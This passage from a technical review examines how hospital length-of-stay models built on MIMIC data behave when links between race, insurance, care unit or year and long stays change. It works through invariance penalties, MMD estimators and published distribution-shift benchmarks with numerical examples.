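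Referral patterns are one likely cause. A specialist centre receives patients smaller hospitals cannot treat, and these patients may come mainly from particular towns or communities. *Disparities in outcomes of COVID-19 hospitalizations in native American individuals* found that Native American patients stayed about two days longer than White patients and had much lower odds of arriving through the emergency department (odds ratio 0.17). Transfers from other hospitals could explain both findings. If so, a model trained at a referral centre might learn to associate Native American patients with long stays, and its predictions would then be wrong at a local hospital that sends only its sickest patients to that centre.

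Discharge destination is also linked to length of stay. *Correlates of prolonged length of stay after endoscopic transsphenoidal surgery* (2025), a study of pituitary surgery, tested several definitions of a long stay. Under every definition, long stays were more common among patients discharged somewhere other than home and among those without private insurance. The paper also cites a study of 313,144 trauma patients in which discharge destination had the largest effect on length of stay.

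The bond between age and length of stay can depend on whether nursing homes near the hospital have free places. An 85-year-old may leave almost as soon as a 50-year-old with the same illness if a place is free, but will stay longer if there is a waiting list. A model trained at a hospital where older patients have to wait will predict long stays for them.

Insurance rules can have a similar effect. If an insurer must approve a rehabilitation place before a patient can move, its members wait longer than other patients. The cancer study found longer stays among patients with Medicaid or no insurance, while the study of Native American patients found no association between Medicaid and length of stay.

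Insurance type is also associated with how long patients wait for a hospital bed. *Waiting for a hospital bed* (2025) examined long waits in the emergency department after the decision to admit. Among Medicaid patients, the odds of a long wait were 1.62 times those of privately insured patients of the same race for White patients, 1.78 times for Black patients and 1.86 times for Hispanic patients. Medicare patients had less than half the odds of privately insured patients in every racial group. An ICU stay that follows a long wait begins later in the illness, so the first 24 hours in the ICU may capture different stages of illness in different insurance groups.

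### Whether race should be an input

Researchers disagree about whether clinical models should use race. One argument for leaving it out is that many models don't need it. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original version gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance than White women. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well.

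The opposing argument is that race can stand in for causes missing from the data. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026), 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Without race, the model would underestimate a typical Black patient's risk by about three percentage points. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* (2025), where models predicted which children would enter out-of-home care, including race in one type of model narrowed the gap in performance between Black and White children.

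The most relevant test for MIMIC users is *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* by Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026). It uses 376,211 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV to predict whether the patient will be admitted. The researchers trained two neural networks, one with race as an input and one without, from matching starting weights and on the same batches of data. They repeated this 50 times to average out chance differences.

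Overall performance was practically identical, with an AUROC of 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. The results by group were not:

| | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.7% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Black | 53.5% | 43.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Hispanic | 48.9% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. These shifts almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the race labels before running the model. The paper's abstract gives smaller shifts for Black and Hispanic patients because its figures come from a second analysis with equal numbers in every group.

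Licoppe and colleagues conclude that including race may lead to missed or delayed admissions, and they advise checking its effect before including it. The table supports a more limited conclusion. Among the 25,073 Black patients' visits in the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it but wrongly flagged about 774 fewer patients who went home, so its accuracy for this group was slightly higher. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed admission is than a false flag, and a lower decision cut-off could reverse it.

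A deeper problem is that the label records what staff decided, not what patients needed. Staff admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. If Black and Hispanic patients came to the emergency department with milder problems, the model that used race learned a real difference in need. If staff sent home patients who needed a bed, it learned to repeat their mistake. The data can't show which happened. Length of stay has the same weakness, because it depends on when staff choose to discharge a patient.

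Equal error rates don't guarantee equal outcomes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child needs a urine test by catheter. A revised version without race made sensitivity more equal between Black children and others. It also changed the recommendation from no catheter to a catheter for 27 of 112 Black children, and from a catheter to no catheter for 35 of 180 other children. Anderson and colleagues then estimated the expected value of the outcomes from costs to patients and insurers, and found no significant change overall or in the gap between groups.

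This evidence is weaker than it seems. The revised version also added two new predictors, so the comparison doesn't isolate race. With fewer than 300 children, it could also easily have missed a real difference in outcomes.

Most of the debate over including race assumes that the model will be used on the population it was trained on. The argument for leaving race out is stronger if the model might be used at another hospital. In the Bayes example, using the subgroup gains ten points of accuracy if the link holds and loses fifty if it reverses, so it improves expected accuracy only if the chance of a reversal is below one in six. In MIMIC-IV, where recorded race has almost no relation to length of stay, the possible gain is probably much smaller. Leaving race out of a length-of-stay model seems the better default, provided the researcher also trains a version with race and compares calibration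 in each subgroup.

A hospital can leave race out of the model and still keep it in the dataset. Velichkovska et al. and Licoppe et al. both suggest using it to audit models for bias. Without race data, a hospital couldn't calculate any of the subgroup figures above or notice that the link between race and long stays had changed.

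## An experiment that reverses the link between race and long stays

In *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, Mark Goldstein and colleagues at New York University and Apple tested how a length-of-stay model performs when the link between race and long stays reverses. They split MIMIC patients so that White patients mostly had short stays in the training data and long stays in the test data. They also tried to train a model that would predict well despite the reversal, even if many records lacked the patient's race.

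### The split

All the patients had spent at least a day in intensive care. The model used demographics and the first day's laboratory results and vital signs to predict whether a stay would exceed 2.5 days, one of several thresholds in use. The nuisance variable was whether the record listed the patient as White.

The training and validation data consisted mostly of White patients with short stays and other patients with long stays. The test data had the reverse pattern, so a model that learned to treat White race as a sign of a short stay would be wrong about most test patients.

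The researchers then hid the race of 80% of the patients not recorded as male. If about 43% of the patients were women, as in the MIMIC-IV cohort of Bharti and colleagues, this hid race in about a third of the records.

The paper doesn't give the number of patients, the share of long stays or the strength of the link. It refers readers to its code for details, but the repository, *missing-mmd*, has only a placeholder page stating that the code will be released before the April 2022 conference.

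These gaps matter because a split of this kind can easily change prevalence too. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients are White, and half of each group stays long. If the training set contains the 350 short-stay White patients and the 150 long-stay patients of other races, its prevalence is 30%. The test set then contains the 350 long-stay White patients and the 150 short-stay patients of other races, so its prevalence is 70%. A model that had learned only that long stays are uncommon would fail on this test set without using race. Discarding 200 White patients from each set would prevent this. The researchers don't report whether they did anything similar, although the theory behind their method requires equal prevalence.

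### Why independence from race protects the model

Let Y be the label (long or short), Z the nuisance variable (White or not) and X the model's inputs. The method assumes that the data at every hospital follow

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Y, Z)

and that only the middle factor differs between hospitals. So the share of long stays is the same everywhere, and long-stay White patients have the same range of first-day results everywhere. The racial mix among long-stay patients can change, as can the mix among short-stay patients.

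The model's output must be independent of Z given Y. This means that its scores must have the same distribution for White patients as for others, both among long-stay patients and among short-stay patients. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) connects this condition with equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires the same sensitivity and specificity in every group.

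A model that meets the condition performs equally well at every hospital in the family. The proof is short:

1. Suppose 60% of long-stay patients in the training data score above 0.5. By the condition, this is true of long-stay White patients and of long-stay patients of other races.
2. P(X | Y, Z) is the same at the new hospital, so 60% of each group score above 0.5 there too.
3. Any mixture of two groups that both have 60% also has 60%. The racial mix among long-stay patients therefore makes no difference.
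4. The same reasoning works for short-stay patients and for any other cut-off. Since the share of long stays is also unchanged, scores and labels go together exactly as they did in training.

Goldstein and colleagues prove the result for the log-likelihood, but it also holds for accuracy, AUROC and overall calibration, because these metrics depend only on the joint distribution of scores and labels.

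The theorem guarantees that performance will be equal but not that it will be good. A model that gives every patient the same score meets the condition perfectly, so training must also reward correct predictions.

Meeting the condition also makes predictions less accurate if the link never changes. In the earlier Bayes example, a model that uses only the clinical sign meets the condition and gives patients with the sign a 70% chance of a long stay in both subgroups, although the true chances at the training hospital are 90% and 37%.

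### The penalty

To push a model towards independence, the researchers need a number that measures how far two sets of scores differ. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares patients in pairs. A function called a kernel gives each pair a similarity, close to 1 for nearly equal scores and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

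If the groups have the same distribution of scores, a patient resembles the other group as much as their own, and the result is zero. (Strictly, this formula gives the square of the discrepancy.)

Suppose two long-stay White patients score 0.3 and 0.5, and two long-stay patients of other races score 0.7 and 0.9. The kernel exp(−d²/0.08), where d is the difference between two scores, gives a similarity of 1 for equal scores, 0.61 for a difference of 0.2, 0.14 for 0.4 and 0.01 for 0.6.

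- Within each group, two of the four ordered pairs match a patient with themselves (similarity 1) and two have a difference of 0.2. The average is 0.80.
- Between the groups, the differences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.22.
- MMD = 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16.

If the second pair also scored 0.3 and 0.5, all three averages would be 0.80 and the MMD would be zero. Goldstein and colleagues leave out the self-pairs, which makes little difference in large batches. With a suitable kernel, the MMD also distinguishes groups that have the same average score but different spreads.

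Training then maximises

log-likelihood − λ × (MMD among long-stay patients + MMD among short-stay patients)

where λ sets the weight of the invariance penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. The MIMIC experiment used λ = 1.

### When race is missing

Calculating the penalty requires each patient's race. When race is missing for some patients, the simplest option is to calculate the penalty only on the others, but this can mislead in both directions.

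Suppose there are 100 long-stay White patients and 100 long-stay patients of other races, and half of each group get a high score. The model meets the condition. Now suppose that staff always record race for English speakers but record it for other patients only when they are very ill, which here means a high score. All the White patients speak English, and so do half of the others, among high and low scorers alike. The known records then contain:

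- 50 high and 50 low scores for White patients
- 50 high and 25 low scores for the others

The share of high scores appears to be 50% in one group and 67% in the other, so the penalty pushes the model away from a correct solution. The same recording habits can just as easily hide a real gap. If only 30 of 90 patients of other races had high scores, the known records would contain 30 high and 30 low scores. The penalty would then detect no gap, although the true shares are 50% and 33%.

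In the MIMIC experiment, race was missing mainly for women. With men making up 57% of all patients, about 87% of those with known race would be male. A penalty calculated on these patients mostly enforces independence among men, so the model may still treat women of different races differently.

The researchers propose three ways to estimate the penalty for the whole population. Each needs one or both of two extra models. One model uses a patient's inputs and label to estimate the chance G that the patient's race is on record, and the other uses them to estimate the chance m that the patient is White.

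The *reweighted* estimator counts each patient whose race is recorded 1/G times. If race is recorded for one woman in five, each of those women counts five times. Because the MMD works on pairs, a pair of such women counts 25 times.

The *regression* estimator uses m in place of race for every patient. If one patient has an 80% chance of being White and another has a 30% chance, their pair counts 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 towards the average within the White group, and the rest of its weight goes to the other combinations.

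The *doubly robust* estimator starts from m and corrects it with the known records. The idea is easier to follow for a simpler quantity, the share of patients who are White. Suppose that the true share among some women is 70%, that the race model wrongly gives 60%, and that one woman in five has her race on record. Each woman then contributes:

- 0.6 if her race is missing
- 0.6 + (1 − 0.6) / 0.2 = 2.6 if her record lists her as White
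- 0.6 + (0 − 0.6) / 0.2 = −2.4 if it lists another race

The expected average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3 × −2.4) = 0.70, which equals the true share even though m is wrong. The estimator would also be right if m were correct and G were wrong, which is why it has its name. But single contributions can be as low as −2.4 or as high as 2.6, while the true share is 0.7, so an estimate from a small sample can be far off.

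All three estimators assume that, among patients with the same inputs and label, the chance of a missing entry doesn't depend on race itself. The experiment satisfies this assumption because the researchers hid race according to sex, but real records may not satisfy it. If patients of one race decline to answer more often than equally ill patients of another, none of the three estimators is reliable. Apple researchers later studied this harder kind of missingness in *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023), but to estimate an average rather than an invariance penalty.

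### What the experiment found

The table shows accuracy on MIMIC and on a second task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. The background texture appeared with one digit in training and with the other in testing. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network relying only on the digit's shape could reach about 75% accuracy at best.

| Training method | MIMIC, training | MIMIC, test | Digits, training | Digits, test |
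|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71% | 64% | 90% | 13% |
| Penalty on patients or images with known Z only | 68% | 64% | 74% | 63% |
| Penalty with Z known for all | 70% | 66% | 76% | 74% |
| Doubly robust estimator | 70% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| Regression estimator | 71% | 66% | 76% | 73% |

On the digits, a network trained without the penalty relies on the texture and does far worse than guessing after the reversal. Adding the penalty raises accuracy almost to the maximum achievable. In a simulation with invented numbers, the full-data penalty raised test accuracy from 67% to 80%.

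On MIMIC, the best result is a gain of two percentage points. One likely reason is that the ordinary model used race only a little, leaving little to correct. If race had been an input and had matched the training label in, say, 90% of cases, the model could have reached 90% training accuracy from race alone, but it reached 71%. Either the link was much weaker than that, or race was not an input, which seems likely in a study of missing race data. In the second case, the model may have had to infer race from proxies such as oxygen readings, which identify it only roughly.

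Without a penalty, the measured dependence was also weaker on MIMIC, with an MMD of 0.017 in the training data against 2.05 on the digits. This comparison is rough, because the MIMIC figure varied by 0.02 between training runs, which is more than the figure itself.

The seven-point fall from 71% to 64% also doesn't measure the effect of the reversal alone. The 71% comes from patients the model was trained on, so some of the fall may be overfitting. Accuracy on held-out patients with the original link would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report it. The model with the full-data penalty still loses four points, although under the theorem it should lose none. Overfitting could explain this loss too, as could a change in prevalence or a penalty that didn't produce independence beyond the training data.

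Each figure is an average over three training runs with different random starting points. The standard deviations across runs are at most one point of test accuracy, but every run uses the same test patients, so they don't include the chance variation in which patients were in the test set. If two models disagree on 10% of patients, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 points with 2,000 test patients and 1.4 points with 500. The size of the test set is unknown, so a two-point gain could be convincing evidence, as it would be with 2,000 patients, or weak evidence, as it would be with 500.

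The doubly robust estimator did worse than no penalty. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to high variance during training. They trained in batches of 4,000 patients and used three-quarters of each batch for the main part of the penalty. If 90% of the training patients follow the race link, only about 300 of those 3,000 are long-stay White patients or short-stay patients of other races, or about 150 of each if they are equally common. Hiding race for most women leaves about 100 of each, and the estimator multiplies the weight of the few women whose race is still visible. In repeated draws from the simulation, the regression estimate was also more stable than the doubly robust one.

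The researchers recommend trying all three estimators and choosing by results on the validation data, although they give no MIMIC result for the reweighted estimator. Race and long stays are linked in the same way in the validation data as in the training data, so validation accuracy can't show which model will predict well if that link reverses. The choice then depends on the estimated penalty, which is noisy.

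The reversal is artificial, because the researchers created it by choosing which patients went into each set. That is a fair test of whether a method can work, but it doesn't show that a hospital should expect a seven-point loss, or a two-point gain from the penalty. The paper gives no AUROC, calibration or accuracy by race for MIMIC, so readers can't tell which patients gained from the penalty.

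### Does a long stay cause the first day's results?

The assumption that P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed is natural when the label is a disease, because the disease causes the inputs. Pneumonia, for example, lowers blood oxygen in much the same way in Boston and in Denver. Length of stay doesn't cause the inputs, since a discharge on day 4 can't affect a lactate test on day 1. The patient's physiology affects both the test and the stay, while the hospital's discharge habits affect only the stay.

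A subgroup of 100 patients might include 40 who are very ill on the first day and 60 who are mildly ill. At the training hospital, the 40 stay long and the 60 leave quickly. A second hospital has the same mix of patients, but 30 of the mildly ill also stay long because they have to wait for a nursing home place. Only 40 of its 70 long-stay patients (57%) were very ill on the first day. P(X | Y, Z) has therefore changed, so the second hospital is outside the family that the theorem covers. A model that flags the very ill finds every long stay at the first hospital but only 57% of them at the second, whatever penalty was used in training.

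Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition depends on this direction. If the label causes the inputs, the output should be independent of the nuisance variable given the label, as in the MIMIC experiment. If the inputs cause the label and some shared cause links the label to the nuisance variable, the output should be independent of the nuisance variable overall. When long stays are more common in one group, a model that meets the first condition will usually give that group higher scores on average, which violates the second.

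The same theorem provides the best defence of the experiment. Even when the inputs cause the label, the first condition can be the right one if the link between race and the label comes purely from which patients enter the data, as it did with MIMIC. If the researchers assigned patients at random within each combination of race and label, then the long-stay White patients in training and testing, for example, are two samples of the same population. P(X | Y, Z) is therefore equal in both sets, regardless of what causes what.

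That answers the objection for this experiment, but it also means that the experiment cannot test the assumption. Differences between hospitals usually come from referrals, illnesses and discharge arrangements rather than from sorting patients by race and length of stay. These differences can change the first-day results of long-stay patients within each race.

A long stay is partly a proxy for severe illness, which does cause abnormal first-day results. The method would therefore be a reasonable approximation where severity explains most of the differences in length of stay, but it fails for patients who are well enough to leave and have nowhere to go.

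In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) consider attributes that cause the outcome, as a high body mass index can cause thickening of the heart muscle. A hospital with more patients with a high index will also have more disease, so they call a fixed P(Y) potentially unrealistic in healthcare. They prove that in this situation a model that uses the attribute as an input stays correct when the attribute becomes more or less common, while a model that ignores it generally does not. Forcing the output to be independent of the attribute doesn't solve the problem. Jacobsen and Miller worked on both this paper and the MIMIC experiment.

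In one of their simulations, a high reading indicated disease in one group and health in the other. The model without the group variable did worse than guessing once more than 80% of patients came from the second group, while the model with it performed as well as before the shift. When they instead simulated a spurious link, the invariant model was only slightly more robust than an ordinary one.

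Using real heart tracings, Blaas and colleagues raised the share of test recordings from patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age as an input helped slightly for some diagnoses, but not consistently, and it did not lower the AUROC.

This suggests treating age and race differently when predicting length of stay. Age plausibly affects how fast a patient recovers, so it belongs among the inputs. Recorded race is more likely a proxy for referral routes, insurance and other circumstances, which makes it a better candidate for a penalty.

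A hospital with some labelled patients of its own can check part of this. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, test each part of the data in turn. To test whether P(X | Y, Z) has changed, they reweight the patients so that both sites have the same mix of labels and demographics, then compare the average inputs. They applied these tests to a model of skin conditions trained on 12,024 US cases and used on 1,843 from Colombia, and found shifts in age, in the frequency of some conditions within demographic groups, and in the images themselves. A penalty that allows only one factor to change is not guaranteed to work when several change together.

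### Other penalties, and newer ones

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the same family of shifts but first reweight the training data to remove the link. Each patient gets the weight P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z). If half the stays are long, half the patients are White and 80% of patients follow the link, a patient who follows it gets 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 and one who breaks it gets 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5. An MMD penalty then makes the model's internal representation independent of Z overall. Without the weights, this penalty would also remove real information about length of stay, because race and length of stay are correlated in the raw data. Training would be unstable with the weights alone, because it would depend heavily on the few patients who break the link.

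Makar and colleagues also warn that a model can overfit the penalty, making the MMD smaller on the training data than in the population. They reject any model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero. The MMD values published for MIMIC come from the training set, so the reported 0.00 for the full-data and regression methods is weak evidence of independence among new patients.

Reweighting has the same limitation that Blaas and colleagues describe. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) explains that breaking the link by weighting is enough only if the nuisance variable doesn't cause the outcome.

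Newer penalties mostly improve how dependence is measured. *DISCO* (2025) replaces the MMD with conditional distance correlation, which detects non-linear dependence between variables of any kind. A naive calculation compares patients in threes, so a batch of 4,000 needs a table of about 64 billion numbers. The paper gives an exact method that reduces this to the order of 16 million. *MIMM-X* (2025), designed for medical images, handles several nuisance variables at once. It divides the network's internal features into one part for the diagnosis and one for each nuisance variable, then penalises the information that the first part shares with the rest. That would suit hospital records, where race, insurance and language overlap, but a better measure of dependence does not help at a hospital where P(X | Y, Z) has changed.

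Researchers still test models on data with reversed links. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) targets data in which the link between the label and a nuisance variable is weaker or reversed, and evaluates a model by its lowest accuracy across all combinations of the two. On MIMIC, this would mean calculating four accuracies, including one for long-stay White patients, who were rare in training and common in the test.

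*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the reversal in a simulation with two features, shape and colour. As colour predicts the label better in training, the ordinary model's test accuracy collapses, while a model that uses only shape stays near 85% accuracy in both the training and test sets. The modeller could select the stable feature in that simulation because it was a separate input, but first-day ICU records don't separate it this way, since some clinical inputs are also proxies for race.

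## Testing on differences in insurance, care unit, year and hospital

The reversed link between race and long stays was artificial, but hospital records also contain natural differences. Medicare patients differ from privately insured ones, a cardiac unit treats different illnesses from a trauma unit, and a hospital's routines change over the years. A researcher can train a model on records from one insurance type, care unit or period and test it on records from another.

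Five papers published between 2019 and 2023 tested length-of-stay models across differences in insurance, care unit, year or hospital. The models were mostly tree ensembles and simple recurrent networks, which predate the pretrained health-record models of 2026, so their scores are outdated. The reasons they failed are still relevant because they lie mostly in the data.

### Building the test

The researcher chooses a variable that the hospital knows when the model runs, such as care unit or insurance type. All patients in one category, for example those in cardiac units, become the out-of-distribution test set. The researcher randomly splits the remaining patients into training, validation and in-distribution test sets. The researcher tunes the model only on the validation set, because after tuning on cardiac patients, the test would no longer measure performance on an unfamiliar group.

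Suppose a model trained on general patients has an AUROC of 0.78 on held-back general patients and 0.72 on cardiac patients, a shift gap of −0.06. Cardiac patients may simply be harder to predict. To test this, the researcher trains a second model on half of the cardiac patients and tests both models on the other half. If the second model reaches only 0.73, training on general rather than cardiac patients lowered the AUROC by 0.01, and the other 0.05 of the gap would remain even with a model trained on cardiac patients. For a fair comparison, the two models need training sets of the same size.

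Accuracy also depends on prevalence, so for each test set the researcher should report the model's accuracy alongside the accuracy of predicting that every stay is short.

It is also best to choose the split before seeing any results. Gardner and colleagues instead built TableShift, a collection of 15 prediction tasks, by keeping only tasks on which well-tuned models had a clear shift gap. Where several splits seemed plausible, they chose the one with the largest gap. That makes sense for a benchmark of difficult cases, but the size of its gaps is weak evidence of how often a model fails when the population changes.

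### Insurance

The length-of-stay task in TableShift uses 23,944 patients from MIMIC-III and defines a long stay as more than three days. Gardner and colleagues trained models on 8,634 patients with any insurance except Medicare. They tested them on another 1,080 non-Medicare patients and on 11,835 Medicare patients. Long stays occurred in 39.8% of the non-Medicare test patients and 45.6% of the Medicare patients.

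The table gives the accuracy of several methods. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are programs that train boosted trees. During training, Group DRO gives extra weight to the insurance group the model currently predicts worst. The MMD method penalises differences between insurance groups in the network's internal representation. The first row is calculated from the shares of long stays.

| Method | Other insurance | Medicare | Gap (points) |
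|---|---|---|---|
| Call every stay short | 60.2% | 54.4% | −5.8 |
| CatBoost | 71.0% | 67.4% | −3.6 |
| XGBoost | 71.0% | 66.9% | −4.1 |
| LightGBM | 68.9% | 65.5% | −3.4 |
| Plain neural network | 59.9% | 54.4% | −5.5 |
| Group DRO | 60.2% | 54.4% | −5.8 |
| MMD penalty | 60.2% | 54.4% | −5.8 |

The headline gap for this task is −3.39 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, the same as in the LightGBM row. The 95% interval runs from about −6.3 to −0.5, so the gap is probably real but could be very small. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small non-Medicare test set.

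However, a rule that calls every stay short loses more accuracy between non-Medicare and Medicare patients than any of the boosted-tree models. LightGBM beats that rule by 8.7 points among non-Medicare patients and by 11.1 points among Medicare patients. Its lower accuracy in the Medicare group may therefore arise because long and short stays are closer to equally common there, which makes guessing harder, and doesn't show that it separates them less well. Comparing AUROC in the two groups would help to settle this.

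In the corresponding task of predicting deaths in hospital, LightGBM did lose most of its advantage when the type of insurance changed. Gardner and colleagues trained on patients with neither Medicare nor Medicaid. LightGBM beat the rule "everyone survives" by 3.1 points on similar patients but by only 0.7 points on patients with Medicare or Medicaid.

The Medicare split is also largely an age split. Medicare covers Americans from the age of 65, and younger people qualify mainly through disability, so a training set without Medicare patients contains few older people. Boosted trees can't extrapolate beyond the ages in their training data. A tree whose highest age split is at 62 can't use age to distinguish a patient of 64 from one of 88. To study insurance itself, a researcher could compare Medicare and non-Medicare patients aged 60 to 69, although the two groups would still differ in age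 by a few years.

None of the robustness methods that Gardner and colleagues tried on this task, including the two in the table, did better than predicting that every stay would be short. These methods train neural networks, and the plain network also learned nothing useful from these inputs, so the task is a poor test of whether the methods protect against shift.

The results for all 15 tasks are more informative. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods and found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together (correlation 0.81). No method consistently beat boosted trees. On average, CatBoost reached 99.4% of the best out-of-distribution accuracy any method achieved on a task, while Group DRO reached 96.2% on the ten tasks where it could run. The robustness methods tended to have smaller gaps between the two accuracies, but only because their in-distribution accuracy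 was lower, which does not help a hospital.

The gap was also larger where prevalence changed more (correlation 0.71). Part of this relationship is arithmetic, as the Medicare figures show. The same effect appears for race in another task in the collection, which predicts diabetes from a telephone survey, training on White non-Hispanic respondents and testing on everyone else. The published gap is −4.48 points. But diabetes affected 12.7% of the first group and 17.4% of the second, so always predicting no diabetes would be 4.7 points less accurate on the second group. Accuracy alone therefore gives no evidence that the models were worse at telling which of the other respondents had diabetes.

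### Care unit

Schrouff and colleagues split MIMIC-III by care unit. They trained on the medical, surgical and trauma units, which they counted as general intensive care (17,641 patients), and tested on the coronary care and cardiac surgery recovery units (10,442 patients). They used a recurrent network to predict whether a stay would last more than three days. Its inputs were 59,351 features from the first 24 hours, excluding the reason for admission. The table gives the network's accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

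| Patients | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Aged 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Aged 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Aged 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Aged 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. The largest gap between age groups stayed near 7 points, but patients aged 45 to 64 were 5.2 points behind the best age group in the general units and only 1.0 point behind in the cardiac units.

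The evidence that the sex gap grew is weaker than it looks. The in-distribution test set was a tenth of the general patients, or about 1,760 people, half of them women, so the standard error of the sex gap in the general units is about 2 points. The 2.7-point gap in the cardiac units is convincing because it comes from more than 10,000 patients, but the gap in the general units may have been just as large. Averaging over ten training runs doesn't remove this uncertainty. Schrouff and colleagues also found no significant change in equalized odds.

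They then tried to remove the age gap by adjusting the finished model's outputs until error rates in the general units were practically equal across age groups. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the accuracy gap from 7% to 11.4% and the difference in error rates between age groups from 0.05 to 0.16.

The adjustment is fitted to the model's errors in one population, so it can make predictions worse in another that doesn't share those errors. Suppose the model wrongly flags too many short-stay patients over 65 in the general units as long-stay, and the adjustment raises the decision cut-off for patients over 65 from 0.5 to 0.6. If the model never had that problem with cardiac patients over 65, the higher cut-off only makes it miss more of their long stays.

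### Finding out what changed

To see why the results differed, Schrouff and colleagues used the same reweighting tests as on their skin-condition data. They began with a diagram of assumed causes. Age and sex affect earlier illnesses, all of these affect treatment, and so on up to length of stay. They then tested whether each variable differed between the two types of unit by more than its causes could explain:

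1. Train a classifier to tell general from cardiac patients, using only the causes of the variable in question.
2. Weight each patient by one divided by the estimated probability of the type of unit they were actually in.
3. Compare the variable's weighted average in the two types of unit.
4. Repeat this on resampled patients, and adjust the p-values where a variable has several components, such as 30 different illnesses.

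For example, suppose the general units and the cardiac units have 1,000 patients each, with 400 over 65 in the general units and 600 in the cardiac units. In both, vascular disease affects 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, so the overall rate is 14% in the general units and 16% in the cardiac units. A general patient over 65 gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and a younger one gets 1/0.6 = 1.67. After weighting, older and younger patients count equally in both types of unit and both rates become 15%, so age explains the whole difference.

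Now suppose the cardiac units have rates of 15% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. Their weighted average is 22.5%, still well above 15%, so age alone can't explain the change in vascular disease.

In the real data, the cardiac patients were older and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. Five of 30 earlier illnesses differed after adjustment for age and sex, and so did treatments. Once the other variables were balanced, laboratory results and vital signs did not differ significantly (p = 0.45), and neither did length of stay (p = 0.18).

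The last two results are weak evidence of stability. The classifier identified the type of unit from age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments with 87.2% accuracy, which means few patients in one type had close counterparts in the other. A small number of patients therefore receive much of the weight, and the test can miss even a substantial change. Schrouff and colleagues say that the test on length of stay may have had too little power. The procedure also depends on the assumed diagram and compares only averages.

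### Year

MIMIC-III hides true admission dates, but Nestor and colleagues obtained the years under a special data agreement. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, which changed the codes for its measurements. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. If a model is trained on item 211, that column will be empty for every patient recorded in the new system. To avoid this, Nestor and colleagues had clinical experts sort the 181 raw items into 68 groups by meaning, so both heart rate codes went into one column.

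The table shows AUROC for stays of more than three days. The largest drop is the AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus the AUROC in the worst later year. GRU-D is a recurrent network designed for data with many missing values.

| Model | Raw items, random split | Raw items, largest drop | Grouped items, random split | Grouped items, largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.70 | none |
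| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 | none |

In a random split, grouping the items barely helps the random forest. Only the test on later years shows how much the raw version depended on the old record system. Two automatic alternatives, compressing the raw items statistically and matching their text descriptions to a medical dictionary, did not fully solve the problem. However, grouping by hand means another hospital has to make its own list.

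The largest drop can also make a model that starts badly look more stable than it is, because a low first score leaves little room to fall. In 2003 the models had only two years of training data, and GRU-D's small drop on raw items may partly reflect a low first score.

Random splits also gave somewhat optimistic scores. The random forest averaged 0.67 on future years with raw items and 0.68 with grouped items, both about 0.03 below the random-split results. Some of that difference probably comes from the smaller training sets in the early years.

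In a separate test on ICU deaths, Nestor and colleagues found that performance declined more slowly over time for privately insured patients than for Medicaid patients. They didn't repeat this comparison for length of stay.

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) followed up with MIMIC-IV, using its three-year groups instead of exact years. They trained models on patients from 2008–2010 and did not update them afterwards. They used eight demographic variables and 141 raw vital signs to predict both long stays, defined as at least three days, and death in the ICU.

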